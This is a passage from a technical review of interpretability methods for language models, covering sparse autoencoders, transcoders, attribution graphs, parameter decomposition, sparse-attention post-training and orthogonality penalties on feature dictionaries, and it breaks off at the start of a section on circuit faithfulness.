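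To measure what an autoencoder misses, researchers replace *x* with *x̂*, run the rest of the model, and see how much the next-token loss rises. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for OpenAI's GPT-4 in which, with an autoencoder of 16 million features standing in for a single layer, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 10% of its pretraining. The rise in loss can be small, because loss falls slowly late in training, but it shows that even a very large dictionary leaves out things the model uses. One response, in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, is to adapt the language model itself to suit its autoencoder.

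Autoencoders are now available for fairly large open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released them for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. But the team says in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

### Transcoders

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the model but not how the model computed them. Even with features from before and after an MLP, the path between them still runs through thousands of neurons, many of them polysemantic. A transcoder replaces that path. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each feature then describes a step of computation. Its encoder direction determines when it activates, and its decoder direction determines what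 it adds to the predicted output.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to cross-layer transcoders at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer *ℓ* is therefore a sum over all layers up to that point:

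*ŷ*(*ℓ*) = Σ *W*dec(*ℓ′* → *ℓ*) *a*(*ℓ′*), for *ℓ′* = 1 to *ℓ*

Here *a*(*ℓ′*) holds the strengths of the features that read at layer *ℓ′*. Training penalizes both the prediction error, summed over layers, and the number and strength of active features.

A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to many layers, gives a shorter explanation when a model repeats the same computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders at each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1. But the model may actually compute through such a chain. With the ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other as the computation went on, which a cross-layer transcoder cannot show.

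Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A Haiku transcoder with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, had an error of 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original model had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

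### Attribution graphs

Transcoders let researchers trace how features affect one another on a single prompt. When transcoders replace all of a model's MLPs, their errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues first correct the replacement model for the prompt they are studying. They add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, at every layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

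With these quantities fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A feature with strength 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 2 to the later feature's input. If a second feature contributes −0.5 and a correction term contributes 1, the total is 2.5, and the later feature becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph records all such contributions as edges. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the correction terms (error nodes) and the candidate next tokens.

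In one example, Haiku completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features that promote the first letter of its word, and the paths meet at features that promote "DAG". A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it to the most influential nodes. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour.

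Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the completeness score as the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels only through non-error nodes. It is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of the influence at each of three steps comes from non-error nodes, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about half.

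In *Circuit Tracing*, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement on one example prompt, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* lets the number of active features vary between layers, and reports that this method scored highest among four architectures on 100 prompts.

Error nodes sometimes hide the whole mechanism. In one example, a user asked Haiku to write malware, and the model refused. The request was a jumble of capital letters and misspellings, and almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. They suggest the transcoder did badly because the prompt was unlike its training text. This matters whenever the method is used on unusual inputs, which are often the ones people most want to explain.

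Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to one word instead of another. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows information going from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to "Sally", which is the interesting part of the computation.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) partly fills this gap. Before normalization, an attention score is a product of the residual stream at the query position, a fixed matrix, and the residual stream at the key position. If SAEs express both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. In the Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and, more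 specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

The number of feature pairs grows quickly, so with 100 active features on each side, one score has 10,000 terms. The method also explains the score at each position separately, although attention to one position depends on the scores at the others. Researchers still have to look by hand for features that suppress attention to other positions. Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders to keep track of which heads carried each effect, but they lost the simple multiplication rule for effects that pass through an MLP.

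It is also unclear how much transcoders add to the neurons they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. In the Gemma family, the share rose from 57.9% at 1 billion parameters to 82.8% at 27 billion.

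Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement for the MLP from its own neurons. They kept only the most active neurons, about 50 per token, and trained a single matrix to adjust the MLP's output. This replacement copied the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder but kept predictions closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders learn to copy therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. Without the matrix, neurons were clearly worse than transcoders, as Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found.

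Transcoder features are still easier to interpret than neurons. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature chosen for a phrase was most active on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while this almost never happened for neurons. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when highly active, but harder when weakly active.

### Parameter decomposition

SAEs and transcoders approximate a model with a new network, so their features do not correspond directly to the model's own weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes a model's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into components that add up to the original model, with the aim that only a few components matter on any one input.

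Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a model's parameters into components that each cover the whole network. On each batch of examples, it estimates how much every component contributes to the output and keeps the largest contributors. The method needs a lot of memory because each component takes up as much as the model itself.

Stochastic parameter decomposition needs less computation because it splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece takes the dot product of the input with one direction and writes the result along another. Suppose a piece reads along (1, 0) and writes along (2, 1). The input (3, 5) has a dot product of 3 with the reading direction, so the piece adds 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3) to the output. The input (0, 5) has a dot product of 0, so removing the piece doesn't change the output for that input. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns,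 which allows for features in superposition.

A second network learns to predict how important each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these importances down while checking that the model's output stays the same when random amounts of the unimportant pieces are removed. The check has to cover many combinations because pieces can cancel out. If one piece raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed them together would miss that both pieces affect the score.

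Bushnaq and colleagues found that random removal was not strict enough. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the combination of unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand it. They report that the stochastic method had previously been applied to at most one layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. They applied the new method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

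The decomposition had 9,972 pieces in use, of which about 205 (2.1%) mattered for an average token. The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all the pieces present, the loss was 2.72, so they add up to nearly the same model. With only the pieces that mattered for each token, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its pretraining. Stricter cut-offs for importance raised the loss to as much as 3.02.

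The decomposition also held up only against a limited search for damaging removals. KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions, rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance would not necessarily be desirable, but these results mean that removing certain combinations of pieces labelled unimportant can still have a large effect.

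When the researchers replaced all four MLPs, their decomposition raised the loss less than equally sparse transcoders did, under three ways of counting active parts. Part of this advantage came from the training goals. Transcoders usually learn to reproduce each layer's output, while the decomposition learns to preserve the model's final output. When the methods had the same goals, the decomposition no longer did better in every comparison, though its results depended less on the choice of goal.

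Parameter decomposition may be more useful for attention, because it can treat attention matrices the same way as MLP matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces that were spread over several heads and had recognizable roles. For example, a pair of pieces in one layer detects the word "it" followed by a form of "to be". A researcher studying one head at a time could easily miss a mechanism like this. Researchers don't yet know whether the method works on models hundreds of times larger.

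### Sparse-attention post-training

In an ordinary attention head, every earlier token receives a positive weight, so some information can flow from each of them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate to each connection between two tokens. Each gate opens with a probability that depends on how well the query and key match, and a closed gate blocks the connection completely. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and only the first gate is open, the head passes on 0.7 times the first token's value and nothing from the others. The rest of the architecture stays the same, so training can start from the dense model's weights.

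Training then minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token loss at or below a chosen target *τ*. It does this by minimizing

open gates + *λ* × (loss − *τ*)

and adjusting *λ* along the way. When the loss is below the target, *λ* falls and the pressure to close gates has more influence. When the loss is above the target, *λ* rises and prediction takes priority. An alternative would be to keep a fixed number of connections for each token, but this would force every head to attend to something at every position. In the sparse GPT-2 model, the average head has far fewer than one open connection per token.

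The researchers retrained two models, each on a single H100 processor:

| Model | Connections kept | Loss before | Target loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 | 7 days |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target, and the sparse OLMo model stayed close to the original on a range of standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test on longer texts, a Llama model of 1 billion parameters with about 0.4% of connections left found a hidden passkey in 92.2% of cases, compared with 92.5% for a dense version.

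The remaining connections form smaller circuits. The researchers used tasks such as naming the person who receives a gift or completing a range of years, and looked for the fewest attention heads or connections that account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. When copying a sequence of letters, for example, sparse GPT-2 used 9 heads and the original used 61. The search used activation patching, which compares pairs of prompts and can miss parts that do the same thing on both, so the true circuits in both models may be larger.

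Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to complete. When cross-layer transcoders were used on dense and sparse versions of GPT-2, an average edge in the sparse model's graph depended on 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the dense model's. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. Working out the attention for one graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

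However, the circuits belong to a modified model. The sparse and dense versions of GPT-2 share some important heads, but far fewer individual connections. Within matching heads, only 5–10% of the strongest connections were the same, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random. A sparse circuit is therefore most useful if people run the sparse model instead of the original, which is plausible because its loss is only slightly higher.

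A toy experiment in the same paper suggests what this could mean for reasoning. The researchers trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one with a penalty on attention connections and one without. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer attends to the digits it has to add, and the next layer looks up the carry only when there is one. The dense model spreads the same information over all the tokens. Both models get the sums right in the examples shown, so the sparse model's procedure is much easier to read but its answers are no better. Similarly, removing more than 99% of the attention connections did little harm on the OLMo benchmarks and brought no general improvement.

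### How the methods compare

The drawbacks in the table below are measured in different units, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition, the drawback is how much of the model's behaviour the description fails to capture, which doesn't affect anyone using the original model. For the two methods that produce a new model, the drawback affects whoever trains or uses that model. The sizes are also hard to compare, because an SAE can cover a single layer of a very large model, while parameter decomposition and weight-sparse training deal with nearly all the weights at once.

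| Method | What becomes sparse | Is the model changed? | Measured cost | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Features active at one point | No | With one layer of GPT-4 replaced, predictions as good as after 10% of pretraining | GPT-4 |
| Transcoder | Features that stand in for an MLP | No | With all MLPs replaced, same next token on 50% of selected prompts (18-layer model) | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
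| Parameter decomposition | Pieces of the weights that matter for each token | No | Loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important pieces | 67 million parameters |
| Sparse-attention post-training | Connections between tokens | Yes, by further training | Loss rises from 3.48 to 3.50 (GPT-2) and from 2.25 to 2.29 (OLMo) | 7 billion parameters |
| Weight-sparse training | The weights themselves | Yes, a new model from scratch | 100 to 1,000 times more compute for the same capability | 416 million parameters, with at most 90% of weights at zero |

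## What orthogonal features make possible

A sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once, but its usual training objective does not keep their directions apart. This matters most for controlling a model, because if the direction for "Mike" is close to the direction for "Paul", strengthening one also raises the readout of the other. Some researchers have therefore added a training penalty on overlap between directions, either to an autoencoder that only describes a model or to one that becomes part of the model.

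### The smallest possible overlap

Take *m* feature directions *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ, each of length 1, in a stream with *d* dimensions. The overlap between two features is their dot product. The mean self-coherence is the average squared overlap over all pairs of different features:

*μ* = Σ ⟨*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ⟩² / (*m*(*m* − 1)), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

It is 0 if all the directions are at right angles to each other and 1 if they all lie along the same line. Some authors instead use "self-coherence" to mean the largest overlap between any two features, as in *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence* (2012).

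When there are more features than dimensions, the mean cannot be zero. The Welch bound, from 1974, gives the lowest value it can take:

*μ* ≥ (*m* − *d*) / (*d*(*m* − 1))

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) derives the bound from the *m* × *m* matrix of all the dot products, including each feature's product with itself. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches vectors along its own axes) add up to *m*. At most *d* of them are nonzero, because the features occupy only *d* dimensions. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of the matrix's entries. That sum is smallest when the *d* eigenvalues are equal, which makes it *d* × (*m*/*d*)² = *m*²/*d*. Subtracting the *m* ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives the bound. For the three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the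 bound is 1/4, and they reach it exactly because each pair has a dot product of −0.5, whose square is 1/4.

Google's Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of 2,304 entries, and researchers often study it with dictionaries of 65,536 features. For these sizes, *μ* is at least 0.00042, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least about 0.02. At that minimum, a typical pair of features is only about one degree from a right angle. But each feature's squared overlaps with the 65,535 others add up to at least 27 on average.

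Directions chosen at random do almost as well, with a sum of about 28. A penalty can therefore remove the extra overlap between directions that ordinary training produces, but it cannot make a dictionary much more orthogonal than a random one.

The average can also hide redundancy. If every feature in a random dictionary had an exact duplicate, half the dictionary would be useless, but each duplicate would add only 1 to a sum of about 28. The overlap between each feature and its nearest neighbour shows the problem much more clearly.

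Even when overlaps are small, a decoder still needs a selection step such as TopK. Suppose 20 features are active with strength 1, the overlaps are as small as the bound allows and behave like random noise, and the decoder reads each feature with a dot product. The typical readout error is √(20 × 0.00042), or about 0.09, so active features read close to 1 and inactive ones close to 0. But there are more than 65,000 inactive features, and their squared readouts add up to about 550, compared with about 20 for the active features. If the decoder multiplied every feature by its readout and added the results, the output would use the whole dictionary and be 28 times too long.

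Keeping only the 20 largest readouts solves most of this, because the largest false readout would be only about 0.4. But with 100 active features, the typical error would be 0.2 and the largest false readout about 0.9, so some inactive features would displace active ones.

### Autoencoders with a penalty on overlap

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an overlap penalty to address two common faults of sparse autoencoders. Both arise because the sparsity goal rewards describing an input with fewer features. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for words starting with E may be active on every such word except "elephant", because the "elephant" feature already includes that information. In feature composition, the autoencoder learns one feature for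 "red square" instead of separate features for "red" and "square". Both faults produce features with similar directions, so penalizing similarity should discourage them.

Comparing all 65,536 features with one another at every training step would take too long, so OrtSAE divides them at random into eight groups of 8,192. Within each group, it finds every feature's nearest neighbour, squares the cosine of the angle between them, and averages the results. It then adds 0.25 times this average to the usual loss. Because the groups change at every step, similar features eventually end up in the same group.

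The first experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 70 features active per token. Compared with traditional autoencoders, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15%. It also did 6% better at removing spurious correlations, a test in which researchers switch off features for something irrelevant, such as gender, to stop a profession classifier from relying on it. The reported "9% more distinct features" means that 9% of OrtSAE's features had no counterpart with a cosine of 0.2 or more in a standard dictionary, while only 1.5% of the standard dictionary's features lacked a counterpart in OrtSAE's.

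The results at layer 20 were similar. The table compares OrtSAE with BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones learn broad features.

| Autoencoder | Mean cosine with nearest feature | Absorption | Composition | Spurious-correlation score (higher is better) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
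| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.490 | 0.308 | 0.843 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.340 | 0.322 | 0.836 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.349 | 0.385 | 0.811 |

OrtSAE had the least overlap and reconstructed the activations almost as well as BatchTopK. Matryoshka had more overlap but did better on absorption and spurious correlations, so separating the directions is not the most effective way to fix these faults.

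The lower overlap improves the theoretical prospects for recovering features. *Two are better than one* (2011) explains that guarantees for every combination of active features require their number to be below 1 divided by the largest overlap, while guarantees for most combinations require it to be below 1 divided by the square of the largest overlap. The largest overlap is at least as large as the average in the table, so a guarantee for most combinations can cover at most 7 active features for BatchTopK and 79 for OrtSAE. OrtSAE's 70 active features could fall within that limit, but only if its worst pairs overlap little more than its average nearest neighbours.

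The evidence for better control is less encouraging. On RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change one attribute of a city inside the model while leaving its other attributes alone, OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka scored about the same. OrtSAE's features were also no easier for a language model to predict from short descriptions, a common measure of legibility.

These tests may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that the nearly random autoencoders mentioned earlier scored 0.73 on a RAVEL-based editing test and 0.87 on legibility, while fully trained ones scored 0.72 and 0.90. If almost random features do this well, we can learn little from equal scores about whether orthogonality helps.

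The same paper shows that an autoencoder may fail to find nearly orthogonal features even when they exist, and that the way it selects active features makes a large difference. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and all equally common. BatchTopK explained about two thirds of the variation but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK, which strictly limits the number of active features in each example, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43%.

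### Fitting a model around its dictionary

OrtSAE changes only how we describe a model, so the model's own computation remains as entangled as before. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) made a nearly orthogonal dictionary part of the model itself. They were motivated by a principle from the study of causality, independent causal mechanisms, which holds that a complex system consists of modules that do not influence one another. If features were such modules, a researcher could change one without altering how the others work.

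Their training loss for the autoencoder is

‖*x̂* − *x*‖ / ‖*x*‖ + *λ* Σ ⟨*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ⟩², summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

where *x* is the original activation vector, *x̂* is the autoencoder's copy and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike OrtSAE's penalty, this one counts every pair and not just nearest neighbours. A full dictionary has about 2 billion pairs, so each training step uses a random sample of 1,024 features.

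Miller and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem about side effects. Their simplified model follows the linear picture, and a dot product reads back each feature's strength. A matrix *A* turns the strengths into scores for the possible outputs, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In this model, adding *δ* to the strength of feature *j* also shifts the readout of every other feature *k* by *δ*⟨*f*ₖ, *f*ⱼ⟩, whereas an ideal intervention would change only feature *j*.

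The theorem bounds the squared distance between the output probabilities that the ideal intervention would give and those that the model produces. Averaged over inputs and over the choice of feature,

mismatch ≤ ½‖*A*‖² × *B* + ½‖*A*‖² × *δ*²(*m* − 1)*μ*

Here ‖*A*‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. *B* is the average total squared readout error before anyone intervenes, and the other term is the extra error from the intervention. The proof follows these errors through the model. Adding up the squared shifts gives *δ*² times the squared overlaps, *A* can enlarge the errors by at most ‖*A*‖, and the softmax at least halves them. If *K* features are active at random, with independent strengths of mean zero and variance *σ*², the bound becomes

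mismatch ≤ ½‖*A*‖²(*m* − 1)*μ*(*Kσ*² + *δ*²)

Lower self-coherence thus lowers the bound on both kinds of error. But (*m* − 1)*μ* is the sum of one feature's squared overlaps with all the others, and in a dictionary of this size the Welch bound keeps that sum above 27. With 20 active features and ‖*A*‖, *σ* and *δ* all equal to 1, the theorem allows a mismatch of about 288. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless *A* shrinks differences greatly. The theorem also leaves out the TopK step, which removes most of the false readouts. It gives a reason to expect less overlap to help, but no estimate of how much. In a small simulation with 12 features in 8 dimensions, Miller and colleagues found that less overlap reduced the mismatch, although the theorem's bound was loose there too.

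The experiment had two stages:

1. Miller and colleagues took an existing TopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and 20 active per token, and trained it further with the penalty. The training text was MetaMathQA, a collection of maths problems with worked solutions.
2. They fixed the dictionary's directions and inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of the model's 26 layers. They then trained the model to predict the worked solutions, using low-rank adaptation, which learns a small correction to each matrix instead of changing every entry freely. The encoder could also adapt.

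All the information in the stream has to pass through the autoencoder, so the later layers can use only what the active features carry. This gives us more reason to consider the dictionary faithful to the model than if it only approximated the model from outside. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* had already adapted a model to its autoencoder this way, but did not require the features to be nearly orthogonal.

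The researchers compared four versions of the model, with the penalty *λ* set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. As the penalty increased, overlap between active features fell steadily, but accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths word problems, neither rose nor fell significantly. GSM8K closely resembles the training problems, so this result does not show whether the penalty would help on longer or unfamiliar ones.

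Part of the reduction in overlap may come from using fewer features. The model with the strictest penalty used about two thirds as many features as the one without a penalty. If the unpenalized model used its whole dictionary, using a third fewer features would by itself lower the minimum sum of squared overlaps from about 27 to 18.

### Swapping one name for another

To test control, Miller and colleagues found 12 features for male first names and chose 30 GSM8K problems about men or boys. They put each name into each problem, then switched off that name's feature and inserted the feature for each of the other 11 names in turn. This gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. An isolated intervention should change the name in the model's answer without changing the calculation.

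With the strictest penalty, the intended name appeared in 74.9% of cases, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The weaker penalties gave results in between. All four models almost always dropped the old name, and none of the penalties significantly changed how often the model reached the right number. At least two of the 30 problems have a wrong answer key (for one about four people sharing 8 gallons of root beer, the listed answer is 350), but this should affect all the models equally. The 3,960 cases also reuse the same few names and problems, so they provide less evidence than 3,960 independent cases would.

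One swap outside the main test shows that a feature's effect can depend on context. In a problem about Mike writing letters, the researchers replaced the "Mike" feature with one active on text about aquariums. The model wrote about "Aquaman" and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year. Someone who knew only the feature's label would probably not have predicted the new name.

The gains on other concepts were uneven. When the researchers swapped animals, the intended animal appeared in 93.4% of cases with the strictest penalty and 90.6% without one. For locations, the rate fell from 60.0% without a penalty to 56.4% with the strictest one. Miller and colleagues point out that a solution often doesn't need to mention the location. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the intended first name more likely to appear.

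The animal swaps also produced a large difference in accuracy, 72.5% with the strictest penalty and 62.8% without it. This difference may not show that less interference protects reasoning, because the gap was 18 percentage points when the researchers inserted the new feature at a strength of 10, and only about 10 points at the standard strength of 200. If side effects of the inserted feature caused the gap, it should have grown with the strength. The strict-penalty model may have been better at these problems to begin with.

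Two further measures compare the model's answers before and after a swap. Wording overlap is the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order. If "Mike writes 12 pages" becomes "Paul writes 12 pages", three of the four words remain and the score is 0.75. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when both answers use the same features in the same proportions. These are the averages for the name swaps:

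| Penalty *λ* | Wording overlap (higher is better) | Difference in features used (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty did slightly better than no penalty on both measures. The two weaker penalties gave no clear gain, and their averages were worse than with no penalty. If overlap were the main cause of these side effects, reducing it a little should have helped a little. Results for the other concepts are inconclusive. With the strictest penalty, wording overlap improved for animals but not for locations, while the features used changed clearly less for locations but not for animals.

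Miller and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the person's name does not affect the numerical answer. Mike and Paul write the same number of pages, so the test shows that a researcher can change an incidental detail without disrupting the calculation, but it does not show that the model reasons better. A harder test would change something the answer depends on, such as switching "given away" to "received" in the pencil problem, and check that the answer goes from 31 to 41.

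### Which angles count

Both penalties measure overlap with the ordinary dot product, which may not be the right measure. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a context vector and that token's output vector. One can transform all the output vectors and compensate in the context vectors without changing any score. Unlike a rotation, such a transformation can change the angles between features.

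For example, suppose two output vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and the context vector is (2, 3). The scores are 2 and 5. If we subtract each output vector's second entry from its first, we get (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. If we also add the context vector's first entry to its second, we get (2, 5). The scores are still 2 and 5, so we can't determine the true angle from the model's predictions alone.

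Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, therefore argue that researchers should work out the appropriate inner product (a generalized dot product) from the model itself. They start from pairs of concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. The change from "king" to "queen", for example, is separable from the change from English to French. Their causal inner product is one that makes such concepts orthogonal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calculates it from the covariance matrix Σ of the output vectors:

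⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*

This inner product is the same as an ordinary dot product taken after whitening, which gives the vectors equal spread in every direction and removes correlations between their entries. It gives orthogonality a practical meaning. In the definition used by *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), moving along a concept's direction makes that concept more likely without changing the probability of any concept that is causally separable from it.

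However, finding orthogonal directions after whitening is weak evidence that a model has organized its concepts orthogonally. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that some of these results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, where random directions are already almost orthogonal. The post finds the same geometry for meaningless concepts and in the whitened output vectors of untrained models. A similar concern applies to *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), which derives an inner product from an autoencoder's dictionary and finds the features approximately orthogonal under it. Evening out a dictionary's spread across the dimensions also brings its average overlap close to the Welch bound.

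The theory also covers only part of the model. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the formal results apply to the last layer, where the model compares context vectors with output vectors. OrtSAE and the model of Miller and colleagues apply their penalties to earlier layers, where these results don't identify the right inner product. Ordinary angles may still be informative. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) explains why training often makes unrelated concepts nearly orthogonal even under the ordinary dot product, but adds that the conditions for this can fail in practice.

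### Features that should overlap

Even with the right inner product, it can be useful for some features to overlap, such as those for concepts that often occur together. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) finds that groups of autoencoder features that are active on the same text also tend to lie close together, much more than they would if their positions were random. Prieto and colleagues showed in their networks that such overlap can let related features reinforce one another. A forum post, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues more generally that the position of each feature matters, and that treating a dictionary as any set of nearly orthogonal directions leaves this out. A penalty that pushes every feature away from its neighbours could erase useful information about which concepts are related.

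Hierarchies create another conflict. Every mammal is an animal, so the two concepts cannot vary independently. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) prove that, in their account of these representations, the direction for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", not to "mammal" itself. If "animal" is (1, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 1), the difference is (0, 1), which is at right angles to "animal", while the two concepts are only 45 degrees apart. The objection about random directions also applies to the evidence for this pattern.

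An orthogonal dictionary can still represent a hierarchy if it stores the differences between levels. It would describe a mammal with two active features, one for "animal" and one for what sets mammals apart. OrtSAE sometimes does this. For example, it split BatchTopK's single feature for the word "Queen" into a feature for the word and another for royal titles in general. Representing a hierarchy this way is less sparse because more features have to be active at once.

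Other autoencoders relax the orthogonality requirement. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before looking for the next. Each new feature therefore describes something the previous one left out, so features at different levels of a hierarchy tend to be orthogonal, while those at the same level can overlap. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies its orthogonality penalty only to the broad features at the top of the hierarchy.

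Some features need more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Seven days evenly spaced around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so Monday has a dot product of 0.62 with Tuesday and −0.90 with Thursday. Days that are closer together have higher dot products, and a model could move forward by any number of days with a single rotation. If the seven days had orthogonal directions, every pair would be equally far apart, and the distances would no longer reflect the order of the days. The evenly spaced days already have the smallest average squared dot product possible in a plane, so an orthogonality penalty could reduce it only by spreading them over more dimensions.

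The same survey lists work that found that models doing two-digit addition represent numbers in spirals. Models may rely partly on the overlap between neighbouring values to do calculations like these. A more suitable penalty would keep the whole plane or spiral at right angles to unrelated features but let the values inside it overlap. The penalties in OrtSAE and *Superposition Without Interference* cannot do this, because they treat each direction as a separate feature.

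## Whether a clean circuit is the one the model uses

A readable circuit helps us understand a model only if the model computes its answers that way. To check this, researchers usually switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the model can still do the task. A wrong circuit can pass this test, because the parts they switch off may have been cancelling one another or cancelling the circuit. Searching for circuits makes a false pass more likely. The pruning method of Gao and colleagues adjusts which nodes are switched on to get a low loss with as few nodes as possible, so it may find a solution that the full model never uses.

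### How a wrong circuit can pass

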